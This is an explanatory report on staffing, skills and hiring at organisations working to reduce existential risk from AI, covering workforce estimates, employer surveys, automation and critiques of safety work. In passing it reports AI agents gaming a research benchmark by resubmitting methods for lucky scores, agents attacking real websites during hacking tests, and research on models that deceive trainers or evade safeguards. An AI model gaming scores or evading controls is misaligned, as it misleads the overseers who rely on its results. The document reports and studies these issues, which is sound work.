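# Recruitment and team composition in organisations working to reduce existential risk from AI

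## The organisations and their workforce

Organisations working to reduce existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) try to prevent advanced AI from causing human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They are research institutes, company teams, government offices, campaign groups and training programmes. In the usual scenarios, people lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves, a small group uses such systems to seize lasting power, or the systems enable many more people to obtain weapons such as engineered pathogens. Most people who do this work call it "AI safety", but the name also covers efforts to fix more ordinary faults in AI products, which makes the field's size hard to measure.

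Experts disagree widely about the size of the risk. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit that recommends AI safety to many of its readers, describes a survey and a forecasting tournament in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*. In the survey, of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster. In the tournament, held in 2022, AI specialists put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3% on average, while forecasters with strong track records put it at 0.38%. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has called the worry about extinction "preposterous". Employers in this field therefore recruit from a profession in which many capable people reject the premise of the work.

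### Kinds of employer

Much of the technical research happens in small non-profits. METR tests how much AI models can do without human help. Redwood Research works on "AI control", meaning ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to get round its safeguards. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) put METR at 31 full-time staff and Redwood at 10, but more than half of the 70 technical groups it lists have five people or fewer. University groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley do similar technical research.

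OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general models, have their own safety teams. Safety staff at these companies can study the models' internals, which outsiders mostly cannot. They work alongside a much larger number of colleagues whose job is to make the same models more powerful.

Governments began hiring in this field in 2023, when Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute to test frontier models. McAleese counts about 75 people there, 50 of them in technical roles. The European Union's AI Office followed in 2024, and he counts 50 people there. Outside government, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) researches policy, while groups such as PauseAI and ControlAI campaign.

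Field-building programmes bring people, money and institutions into the field. BlueDot Impact runs courses for newcomers. It has a staff of seven, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. MATS runs a fellowship, a fixed period of supervised research that often leads to a job.

The field also includes for-profit start-ups. Goodfire, with 29 people on McAleese's list, studies the inner workings of models, and Gray Swan AI works on their security. *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post by someone who helped to build MATS, notes that venture capital now backs a number of AI security firms. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may soon create another kind of employer, a safety standards body without government oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

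There is no agreed definition of which organisations work to reduce existential risk from AI. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) analysed AI safety papers from Redwood, METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but also from Google Research and Meta, where most employees do not work on AI safety. Any count of the workforce depends on which organisations are included.

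### How many people work in the field

People in the field most often cite McAleese's September 2025 estimate of its size, which is about 1,100 full-time equivalents, counting part-time jobs as fractions of full-time ones. Of these, 600 do technical research and 500 do policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. In 2022 he estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical, so by his estimates the field almost tripled in three years.

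He used Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many staff each had. If only part of an organisation worked on AI safety, he guessed the fraction. He then fitted curves to the totals and obtained annual growth of 21% for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff.

The growth rates are less reliable than the totals. McAleese's curves use each organisation's present headcount for every year of its existence, so they reflect the founding of new organisations but not hiring at existing ones. Part of the fivefold rise in non-technical staff probably comes from including organisations that already existed in 2022 but were left out of that year's count. Organisations that existed in 2022 account for about 290 of the 489 people in his 2025 table, nearly three times the number he counted in the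 whole non-technical field in 2022, although some of them have certainly grown.

Readers who work in the field pointed to both undercounts and overcounts in McAleese's totals. One from the Center for Human-Compatible AI said that the figure of 10 for the center should be about 18. He added that the list omitted many Chinese groups and, more seriously, that it counted only employment at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, which excludes, for example, a professor working full-time on the subject in an ordinary computer science department. McAleese accepted the point. His figure of 25 for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence may be too high, since a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the most advanced AI.

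The undercounting looks larger. 80,000 Hours estimates that "a few thousand" people focus on the most important risks from advanced AI, but does not show how it reached that number. It gives better evidence when it reports that nearly 1,000 of the 7,000 or more people who have taken BlueDot's courses now hold full-time AI safety jobs. If McAleese's total of 1,100 were right, former BlueDot students would make up almost the entire field. Either BlueDot defines AI safety jobs broadly or the field is much larger than 1,100, and quite possibly both are true. Even a field of a few thousand would be small compared with other causes. The Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, employs 3,000 to 4,000 people.

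In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published an outside estimate of safety staff at four frontier companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, explains that the companies would not supply numbers, so Olson asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. The firm found 373 people working full time on safety, out of more than 11,000 employees, or a little over 3%.

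OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimates too low and again declined to give their own. Anthropic, for which Glass.ai found 119 safety staff, said that safety work was spread across its main teams and "not siloed into one function". The objection is reasonable, but it makes the company's claim that the estimate is too low impossible to check. Glass.ai's definition was broad in some ways, covering temporary fellows, people who report software flaws for a reward, and staff who protect users' mental health. Many of them would not describe their work as reducing existential risk. McAleese, who defined the field more narrowly, had estimated six months earlier that Anthropic had 40 safety staff. Most of the gap between the two estimates probably comes from the difference in definition.

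Research output on AI safety has grown much faster than any count of the people working on it. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified the papers that a set of machine-learning and AI-ethics venues accepted each year, and found 34 on AI safety in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. Their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, with the sharpest change between 2023 and 2024. Paper counts don't measure the size of the workforce, and a paper's topic is weak evidence of its author's motives. Still, a workforce confined to a hundred or so specialist organisations is unlikely to account for growth on that scale. Many authors must work in university departments and company laboratories that no list of AI safety employers includes.

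The supply of newcomers has grown too. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a spring 2026 overview, forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships that year, roughly twice McAleese's count of everyone employed in the field in 2025.

### Where the first staff came from

For most of its history the field recruited from two overlapping communities, rationalists and effective altruists. The rationalist community formed around LessWrong, a website for essays and discussion on how to reason well. Eliezer Yudkowsky started the site in 2009, having co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. LessWrong was one of the first places where people argued at length about whether a very capable AI would be dangerous. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out what helps others most and then do it, took shape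 around the same time, largely among philosophers and students at Oxford. Many of its members came to think that preventing extinction was among the most valuable things a person could do, and 80,000 Hours, which grew out of the movement, has argued since 2016 that AI could pose a catastrophic risk.

Few others took the idea seriously then, so organisations that wanted staff who did had almost nowhere else to recruit. 80,000 Hours estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on the problem in 2017. Recruitment in such a small field hardly needed formal procedures, because candidates and employers read the same websites, went to the same events and often already knew each other. Many of the people who joined next came from student groups, some of which grew into institutions. MATS, for example, began as a part-time project run by Stanford students.

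*AI safety undervalues founders* argues that the people who started both movements were mostly academics and individual technical workers in the technology industry, and that they therefore left a lasting culture that admires original research more than the ability to build and run an organisation. The post's author builds organisations and admits having a stake in this diagnosis.

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 widened interest in AI far beyond the two circles. It is uncertain how much of the later growth would have happened without deliberate recruitment. 80,000 Hours believes much less would have, and cites a survey of several hundred people in the field by Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. Over 60% of them named a specific field-building project among the most important influences on their choice of path. This is good evidence that such projects reached the people who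 joined, but it does not show how many would have joined anyway. Both organisations have an interest in the answer.

### Who pays

Companies pay for their own safety teams and governments pay for their institutes, but most non-profit jobs have depended on a handful of philanthropic funders. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, gives away money mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money largely from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and also makes grants itself.

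Grantmakers' decisions determine which non-profits exist and how many people each can hire. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts the number of grantmakers at a few dozen worldwide, too few for the applications they receive. According to *AI safety undervalues founders*, they have at times deliberately held back the growth of young organisations. Funding may soon come from more sources. 80,000 Hours thinks it plausible, though far from certain, that a stock-market listing of Anthropic would lead to a surge of donations to AI safety work.

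### Why hiring here is unusual

Organisations that exist to prevent a catastrophe get no quick sign of whether they have hired well. If the catastrophe never comes, it is hard to know whether their staff helped to prevent it. Employers have to judge people by visible results, such as papers, changes in policy or the number of students who find jobs, and each of these can increase without the risk going down. 80,000 Hours warns prospective field-builders that they may never fully see the effect of their work.

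Market forces do not correct mistakes in this field. The people a safety non-profit hopes to protect do not buy anything from it, so they cannot go elsewhere when its work is poor. It survives as long as it can persuade a funder to support it. A critic of the enthusiasm for start-ups in the post *AI safety undervalues founders* replied that, without market forces on the field's side, far more depends on whether the person in charge understands the problem. Start-ups and frontier companies do have customers, but those customers pay for a useful product, and a product can sell well while adding to the danger.

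Some mistakes also harm people outside the organisation. 80,000 Hours says it has seen field-building lead people into less useful work and put off potential allies, though it considers such outcomes much rarer than good ones. Some critics argue that the field has done more harm than good so far, for instance by drawing attention to the economic promise of AI and so speeding up its development. If they are even partly right, a hiring manager has to consider that recruiting a capable, hard-working person could be worse for the world than leaving the post unfilled.

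## Skills and the mix of roles

Since 2024, several organisations have asked employers in AI safety what kinds of people they lack, and the answers overlap a good deal. Employers say that they have plenty of applicants, but that few people can choose a sound project and finish it without much help, and few can manage others. None of the surveys followed new staff to see whether those with the skills employers say they want did better work.

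### Who asked the employers

MATS has run two rounds of interviews on this subject. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams (a pseudonym), Jones and colleagues held 31 interviews of 30 minutes to two hours with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. They promised anonymity and published a distilled consensus, so readers cannot tell how many people held a given view. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for an update. MATS calls the result a synthesis of impressions and warns that he spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical research.

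The other two surveys are less detailed. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* gives the main themes of a 2025 survey of 38 people who run organisations in the field, but no figures. BlueDot talked to more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications, and turned their answers into sample profiles.

All three organisations behind these surveys supply candidates to the employers they questioned, through fellowships, courses, career advice and a job board. BlueDot ends its account of what employers want by inviting readers to take its own course, which it says employers see as a strong sign of motivation. That may well be true, since 80,000 Hours also lists BlueDot's courses first among the programmes its respondents recommended. But the field is so small that the same leaders may have answered more than one survey, so agreement among the four surveys is weaker evidence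 than it would be if they were independent. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also warns that much of the published material on hiring needs comes from a few prolific people and organisations, MATS in particular.

Job advertisements offer a partial check. Between March 2023 and March 2026, 80,000 Hours listed 3,654 AI safety and security positions from 540 organisations on its job board and tagged each with the main skills it called for. An advertisement is firmer evidence than an opinion given in an interview because it shows that an employer wanted to hire. However, it does not show how hard the post was to fill, and many posts, probably especially senior ones, never appear on a public board.

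### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

In the 2024 report yams and colleagues sorted the people who do AI safety research into three types.

- A **Connector** creates new research directions by linking theory to experiment. A typical job is that of a research lead who has a new idea about how a model might deceive its trainers, works out which experiments would test it, and gathers a team to run them. One of their examples is Paul Christiano.
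- An **Iterator** runs experiments quickly within a direction that already exists. Think of a research engineer who takes a known method for detecting deception, tries it on several models in a week, and can say by the end which variation deserves more computing time. Their central example is Ethan Perez.
- An **Amplifier** manages and multiplies other people's work. A research manager at a fellowship, who meets each fellow regularly, gets stuck projects moving and settles disputes over priorities, is an Amplifier. Most field-building organisations consist largely of such people, MATS included.

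Few people fit one type exactly, and the differences blur with experience.

In 2024, most organisations wanted Iterators and hardly any wanted Connectors, because a typical small organisation already had one in its founder, who had started it to pursue an idea and needed people to test it. Another Connector would have brought a different agenda. One interviewee complained that there were plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas were not very good. Many would-be Connectors were applying to MATS and similar programmes, and according to the report, the field may have been attracting more inexperienced ones than it could use.

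A reader objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The objection is a good one. Organisations that do not exist yet cannot answer a survey, and they are the ones most in need of somebody with a new idea. In reply, yams said that the report had deliberately left the needs of new organisations aside, which means that its ranking applies to job vacancies and says little about what the field as a whole is missing. (Founders need further skills, which incubators try to test for.)

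Some types are also easier than others to hire from outside AI safety. Ordinary companies routinely train managers, so organisations often hire Amplifiers with little background in the subject. An Iterator from another field may need six months or more of study. According to yams and colleagues, Connectors almost never come from outside, because people learn to reason about AI safety mainly through long practice, arguing with others who do the same.

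### How the mix changes with size

The same interviews suggest that an organisation's needs change as it grows. Technical organisations with fewer than ten staff put Iterators first and machine-learning engineers second. They had little money, and their founders could usually do the managing themselves. Organisations with ten to 30 staff ranked Amplifiers above Iterators. The need for Amplifiers became strong at around 20 staff, when founders could no longer look after everyone's projects. Safety teams at frontier companies, which had long backlogs of experiments, wanted experienced Iterators most and Amplifiers next.

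Several leaders of growing organisations said they would have liked an Amplifier with strong research vision, but they had noticed that people with such vision tended to be worse at compromise. The job required compromise and the existing leaders could supply the vision, so they looked for good managers with some knowledge of AI safety.

The size bands are a rough guide at best, because the 31 interviews were divided among companies, small and growing non-profits, universities, funders and others, leaving only a handful for each band. One reader, who worked on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside models) at Anthropic, also disagreed, replying that their team considered managers its most important hires and that research engineers mattered more than the report implied.

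Most of the disagreement disappears once the number of people needed in a role is separated from the harm done by one vacancy. One manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators, by yams's estimate. To build a new safety team inside an existing company, yams would look for one or two Amplifiers and five to ten Iterators. A training programme should therefore produce more Iterators, but an employer with no manager may be right to treat that vacancy as its most urgent.

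### The supervision bottleneck

By late 2025, people interviewed by MATS repeatedly complained of a shortage of people able to supervise. A junior researcher needs someone experienced to help choose a project, catch mistakes and decide when to give up. Each senior researcher can do this for only a few juniors before the quality of the help drops. The number of senior researchers therefore limits the number of juniors, and more money does not raise that limit unless the organisation can find another senior researcher to hire. Employers give the few available places to people who need little supervision, mostly those who already have experience. As a result, beginners who might have become good supervisors do not get the experience they would need.

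If five senior researchers can each mentor three juniors, the team can hold 15 juniors, and hiring a sixth senior would raise the limit to 18. If the team instead hires a research manager to take over planning, progress checks and the personal side of supervision, each senior might be able to mentor one or two more juniors, which would raise the limit to 20 or 25. These numbers are invented, but the gain of five to ten places matches the range that yams gave. yams estimates that a manager is "worth" 2.5 to 5 ordinary employees, assuming that the manager accounts for about half the team's output and that the organisation could not otherwise have hired the additional people.

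How much a manager adds depends on what the seniors were spending their time on. Anyone well organised can chase deadlines and run meetings. But if the juniors lack judgement about whether an experiment is worth running, a manager who also lacks it frees very little of the seniors' time, and the limit stays near 15. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* takes a fairly optimistic view, listing research managers among the hardest people to find and arguing that they need not be great researchers.

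Supervision does not limit hiring at every employer. Some large organisations told MATS that they had the capacity to take on more people but that internal headcount rules stopped them.

The hiring managers who spoke to BlueDot had a similar complaint. They wanted people who cared about AI risk and could take responsibility for a piece of work and lead it from the start. Most of their organisations had fewer than 50 staff and could not match the salaries at large technology companies. Employers also rely heavily on references from people they trust, because a bad hire uses up scarce supervision.

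80,000 Hours is more encouraging. Several of its respondents thought that talent, or one to three years building a relevant skill, could be enough when combined with a BlueDot course or a fellowship, except in technical research. The difference comes partly from the jobs in question. BlueDot's sample profiles include research, policy and communications leads, while 80,000 Hours makes an exception for technical research, where MATS found supervision scarcest. The audience may also explain part of the difference, since 80,000 Hours was writing to job hunters it hopes to encourage.

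### What technical candidates lack

MATS considered research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and scope projects well without constant guidance, perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to teach. This skill would also relieve the bottleneck most directly, because a researcher who has it needs fewer meetings with a supervisor.

Interviewees also described more ordinary gaps in engineering. They wanted people who could navigate large existing codebases, judge when quick, rough code is enough and when code has to last, and coordinate with other teams. Few students get to practise these skills. MATS's interviewees suggested that fellowships should give people access to shared computing clusters and large codebases, where they would have to work the way company engineers do.

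Frontier companies separate safety research from the work of putting its results into products. A researcher might find a way to make a model produce fewer harmful answers. An engineer then has to build it into the company's production system without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Nobody can practise this outside such a company, and it takes years of industry experience, so the companies mostly fill these engineering jobs from their existing engineers. A fellow from outside has a better chance at the research jobs.

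### Governance

Governance employers told MATS that candidates mainly lacked the combination of policy knowledge and direct experience of government. Many technically strong applicants did not know which agencies exist, how Congress works differently from the executive branch, or how policy is made. People can learn much of this only by doing the work, including when a proposal has a chance, whom to speak to first, and how to keep a working relationship with someone from the other party. Interviewees therefore thought that a placement in a congressional office or an agency would help a fellow far more than writing a policy paper alone.

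Communication matters more here than in the laboratory, because much of the job is explaining technical matters to non-experts in meetings, memos and briefings. Interviewees also said that success depended on whether people could work with those who disagreed with them, settle for part of what they wanted and tolerate slow procedures, which some strong analysts could not do.

Leaders surveyed by 80,000 Hours thought one to three years of policy experience was plenty, and they counted wide reading, legal work and contributions to public consultations as experience. They also found it hard to hire Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Geography probably explains some of this difficulty. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that governance jobs tend to tie people to Washington or Brussels, and that some public bodies require a particular citizenship or a security clearance.

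The same overview counts some 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance work, and its rough guess is that they produce a few hundred graduates a year. At least a few admitted fewer people than they had room for, despite many applications. That could mean few applicants were good enough, or that the programmes could not tell which ones were. The overview expresses less confidence about governance than about any other part of the field, which is reasonable because so few governance employers have said publicly what they need.

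### Operations, management and security

Vacancies on the 80,000 Hours board differ more between types of employer than the surveys suggest. The table gives the most common skills, and the shares can add up to more than 100% because one post can have several tags.

| Employer or role | Vacancies | Most frequent skills |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI companies | 645 | Information security 49%, software engineering 39%, research 37% |
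| Non-profits | 440 | Research 47%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |
| Public bodies | 386 | Policy 55%, research 48%, software engineering 24% |
| Universities | 229 | Research 86%, policy 22%, information security 20% |
| Leadership roles at all employers | 349 | Management 52%, operations 36%, policy 34% |

More than half of the vacancies at public bodies came from Britain's AI Security Institute, so that row is weak evidence about governments elsewhere. Many small companies don't fit any of the categories.

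#### Security

The surveys of 2024 and 2025 hardly mention information security, the protection of models and computer systems against theft and intrusion. Yet the AI companies asked for it in nearly half of their job advertisements. The surveys mostly questioned people who run research teams and non-profits, while companies hire security engineers through other departments. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that very few programmes train people for this work and that regulators also need such people. It argues that starting more programmes would probably do a lot of good, though how much depends on how the work changes as AI models become better at cybersecurity.

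#### Management and operations

Only 8.6% of advertisements for directors, heads and chief officers are tagged with research skills. The tags record just the main skills, so a director may still need to understand the research. Even so, the low figure is odd for a field where almost all training leads towards research and scientists often end up in charge because nobody else is available.

Operations covers everything that keeps an organisation running. People in the field divide it into "hard" operations, such as finance and law, and "soft" operations, such as running a fellowship. An employer can fill a hard operations role with a good professional who knows nothing about AI safety, but staff in soft operations constantly make small decisions that depend on knowing the field. Leaders surveyed by 80,000 Hours found chiefs of staff, who handle whatever a leader cannot get to, among the hardest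 people to hire. Without a capable head of operations, an organisation may be unable to take on the researchers it has money for.

It is hard to say how severe the shortage is. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that generalist vacancies draw hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations, but it bases this on five unpublished interviews, other unpublished data and anecdotes. Experienced professionals who cannot get into the field would say that the expectations are the problem.

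The question of how much experience a job requires is sharpest in grantmaking. 80,000 Hours describes grantmaking as a job that people often reach after years of becoming expert in a field. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, took that role as his first proper AI safety job after graduate school. One grantmaker, who had also started young, defended hiring junior people by arguing that judgement and commitment do not depend on age, and that even experienced policy advocates rarely find out which of their efforts worked. If feedback in policy work is that poor, people learn less from experience than employers assume, in governance jobs as well as in grantmaking.

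### What automation does to demand

The people MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected AI to change the mix of roles within a few years. Some teams at frontier companies said it had already "completely changed" how they worked. Senior engineers got more out of the new tools than juniors did, because they noticed when a model had designed code badly and told it to try again. Juniors often accepted the model's code, and someone later had to rewrite it. Interviewees therefore predicted that demand for juniors who carry out other people's plans would fall within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations also expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, although hardly anyone had wanted to hire one in 2024.

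Forecasts of this kind have no track record yet. When a reader asked how accurate the 2024 report had proved, MATS replied that it had not formally checked. It had the impression that companies still wanted Iterators but now hoped for people with some of a Connector's traits, or at least exceptional research taste.

Experiments in 2026 support the first prediction, that AI will take over routine research work, better than the second. In one, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, AI agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported a broader comparison covering ten faults, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users whatever the truth) and complying with requests designed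 to bypass a model's safeguards.

Their agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to cure small open models of one fault at a time. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, saw its score and tried again. Five worked side by side for up to 48 hours and could read one another's results. The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

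share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model whose score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The researchers combined the scores from three to five such tests for each fault, giving a method no credit if even one score did not improve. They also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. All had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents found something better than the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

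The comparison was uneven. The humans submitted their ideas without ever seeing a score, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy results is partly luck. Anthropic's own summary, *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, compares the 85% of the deception gap that Claude closed with 20% for the humans. The human figure is an average over six proposals, and Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues say they do not treat the result as a direct comparison, and that researchers at frontier companies might have done better than their paid volunteers.

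A second test in the same study is more relevant to hiring. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. If research taste will be the scarce human contribution, as MATS's interviewees expected, one might have expected the runs that started from a human idea to do better.

People still had to decide which faults mattered and build tests for them before any agent began work, and that is closer to what a Connector does than suggesting a training method is. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine the results. Somebody also has to watch the agents, which cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. This evidence suggests that the researcher most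 exposed to competition from agents is an Iterator who tries variations against an existing test.

Much safety research has no such test. Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that many important tasks are vague and hard to supervise, so automated research on them could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A company might then wrongly believe that its next model was safe. If this is right, automation will increase the demand for people who can judge research, and the field was already short of them when they had only juniors' work to judge. The experiments so far measure what agents can do and don't show that any safety organisation has cut its junior posts.

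### New demand for auditors

Events in 2026 have also increased demand for evaluators, who test AI models and sometimes examine a company's safety practices. During tests of their hacking ability, AI agents attacked real business and government websites. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, and California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing.

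Funding and staff have grown since the companies made their promises, though some of the growth began earlier. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. METR announced the $71 million in August, before the promises, so they cannot have caused that increase. It still employed fewer than 50 people full time. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year. Anthropic arranged to bring in staff from Faculty, the consulting firm Accenture's specialist AI business, and is paying for them.

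The laws have so far created less work than the headlines suggest. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), one sets standards for organisations that employ evaluators and the other creates a registry of them. A group of experts, due to report in November, was to consider whether companies should be required to admit embedded evaluators. The companies' promises have also turned out narrower. OpenAI named four organisations that month whose staff would act as embedded assessors. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem to have permission to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI says it expects to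 deepen the arrangement over time. Demand for auditors has clearly risen, but no count of vacancies shows by how much, and all the talent surveys described above predate the rise.

Auditing calls for a wider range of people than most safety research does. Guidelines by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology and his colleagues list expertise in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, and recommend that audits also examine the incentives inside AI companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio. New auditors also have no established method to learn. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest kind of AI effectively, and that evaluations become less accurate as systems grow more complex.

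Auditors also need to be independent-minded. California state legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want the companies to let them back in. An organisation that depends on such access needs staff who will report what they find anyway. This quality does not appear in any of the four surveys.

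## How work meant to reduce risk could increase it

Some critics, including people inside the field, doubt that more skilled staff would make the world safer. Employers who complain of a shortage of such staff assume that they would. The critics describe several ways in which competent, well-meant work could be net harmful, meaning that its expected harm exceeds its expected benefit, compared with what would have happened without it.

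Most of the disagreement comes from the comparison in that definition. Two people can check that a safety technique ended up in a commercial product, or that a donor to a safety charity also invested in an AI company, and still disagree about whether the work did harm. They cannot observe what would have happened if the technique had not been discovered or the donor had not got involved.

### Safety research that makes AI easier to sell

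If a researcher finds a way to make models behave better, the same technique could make them more pleasant and reliable to use, so a company could sell them sooner. Those sales could attract investment and competitors, which would bring more powerful models earlier and leave less time to learn how to control them.

The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to give the kind of answer that people rate highly. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He thought the simplest plausible ways of controlling AI would all depend on people judging what it did, and that simple versions would run into trouble because people can't always judge. At the time, most researchers he talked to thought training a model on expensive human ratings was impractical, so they had no interest in how the method might eventually fail. He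 wanted to show that it worked so that people would start on the harder problems. It worked well enough that some of his team began applying it to OpenAI's products.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, came out in late 2022 and set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Within two months, Christiano (2023) defended his decision to work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He argued that RLHF had so far added little to the companies' profits, since cruder methods worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed it anyway as it became more valuable. More generally, he expected safety researchers to contribute only a small part of capabilities progress, because they are few and are not trying to speed it up. In a footnote added later, he "wildly" guessed that his work at OpenAI had put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, though not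 among the top ten, and had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

A critic commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought the damage was much greater. They believed that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's success was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a good deal since GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and showed people progress they had not noticed, and that OpenAI could have achieved much the same effect by training the model on examples of good conversations.

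Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it had seemed once they compared numbers. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano was willing to accept. Christiano guessed that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the critic believed the extra money would go much more directly into building general AI than the average AI investment does. The critic also attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect, or at least four to eight weeks, to RLHF.

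Some of this dispute can be tested against evidence. Early in 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that behaved so badly the critic considered it commercially useless. According to an outside guess, Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If the guess is right, RLHF mattered more to the product than Christiano thought. But this kind of evidence can't show how soon someone else would have developed RLHF. Christiano attributed the disagreement to temperament. He tends to think that technologies arrive when the underlying conditions are right, while the critic thinks luck plays a larger role.

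The critic also recalled that people working on RLHF used to justify the work by saying that it might not otherwise happen, so they could hardly claim now that it would have happened anyway. Christiano answered that he had never believed nobody else would do it. Commenters on *The AI people have been right a lot* had a similar argument about interpretability. One doubted that the safety community had made much difference, because companies have commercial reasons to study their own models. If companies would have done the work regardless, safety researchers deserve little blame for any acceleration and little credit for the benefits.

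Even the critic's estimate is less than four months. How much that matters depends on what the field would have done with the time. Christiano expects most of the effective safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to dangerous, so he thinks losing a month before then does little harm. He did accept the objection that he could have waited for others to develop RLHF while he worked on something else, because the more ambitious methods he meant to build on it needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected.

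### Publicity that attracts investors and rivals

A campaigner who wants people to worry about superhuman AI has to persuade them that someone could build it and that it would be immensely powerful. Some listeners will then decide to build it themselves or invest in a company that will.

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) argues that work meant to reduce AI risk has already increased it three times, through DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepMind's first investor, Peter Thiel, was a donor to the organisation now called MIRI and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events, and another early investor, Jaan Tallinn, was an important donor to safety causes. OpenAI's founders were inspired by Eliezer Yudkowsky's arguments about the power of machine intelligence. Two of them, Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever, had signed an open letter on AI safety a few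 months earlier, at a conference held to popularise such ideas. Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. The OpenAI staff who left to found Anthropic in 2021 gave safety as their reason, and Anthropic soon received $500 million from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of a leading donor to effective altruism.

The danger was foreseeable. Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he asked two leaders of the rationalist community, one of them the head of MIRI, whether their campaign might inspire people to speed up AI research. He says both agreed that it might, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh this risk.

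*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* comes from a critic who has long moved in circles close to the rationalists but sees no reason to think that superhuman AI is coming soon. Several readers who discussed it on LessWrong disliked his tone and objected that he treated a divided field as one movement, though one of them, a PauseAI organiser, thought his outline of the history broadly accurate. The donations and meetings are the part of his case that readers can check. He does not estimate when companies like these would have appeared if nobody had warned about AI, and a founder who needed money might have found it elsewhere.

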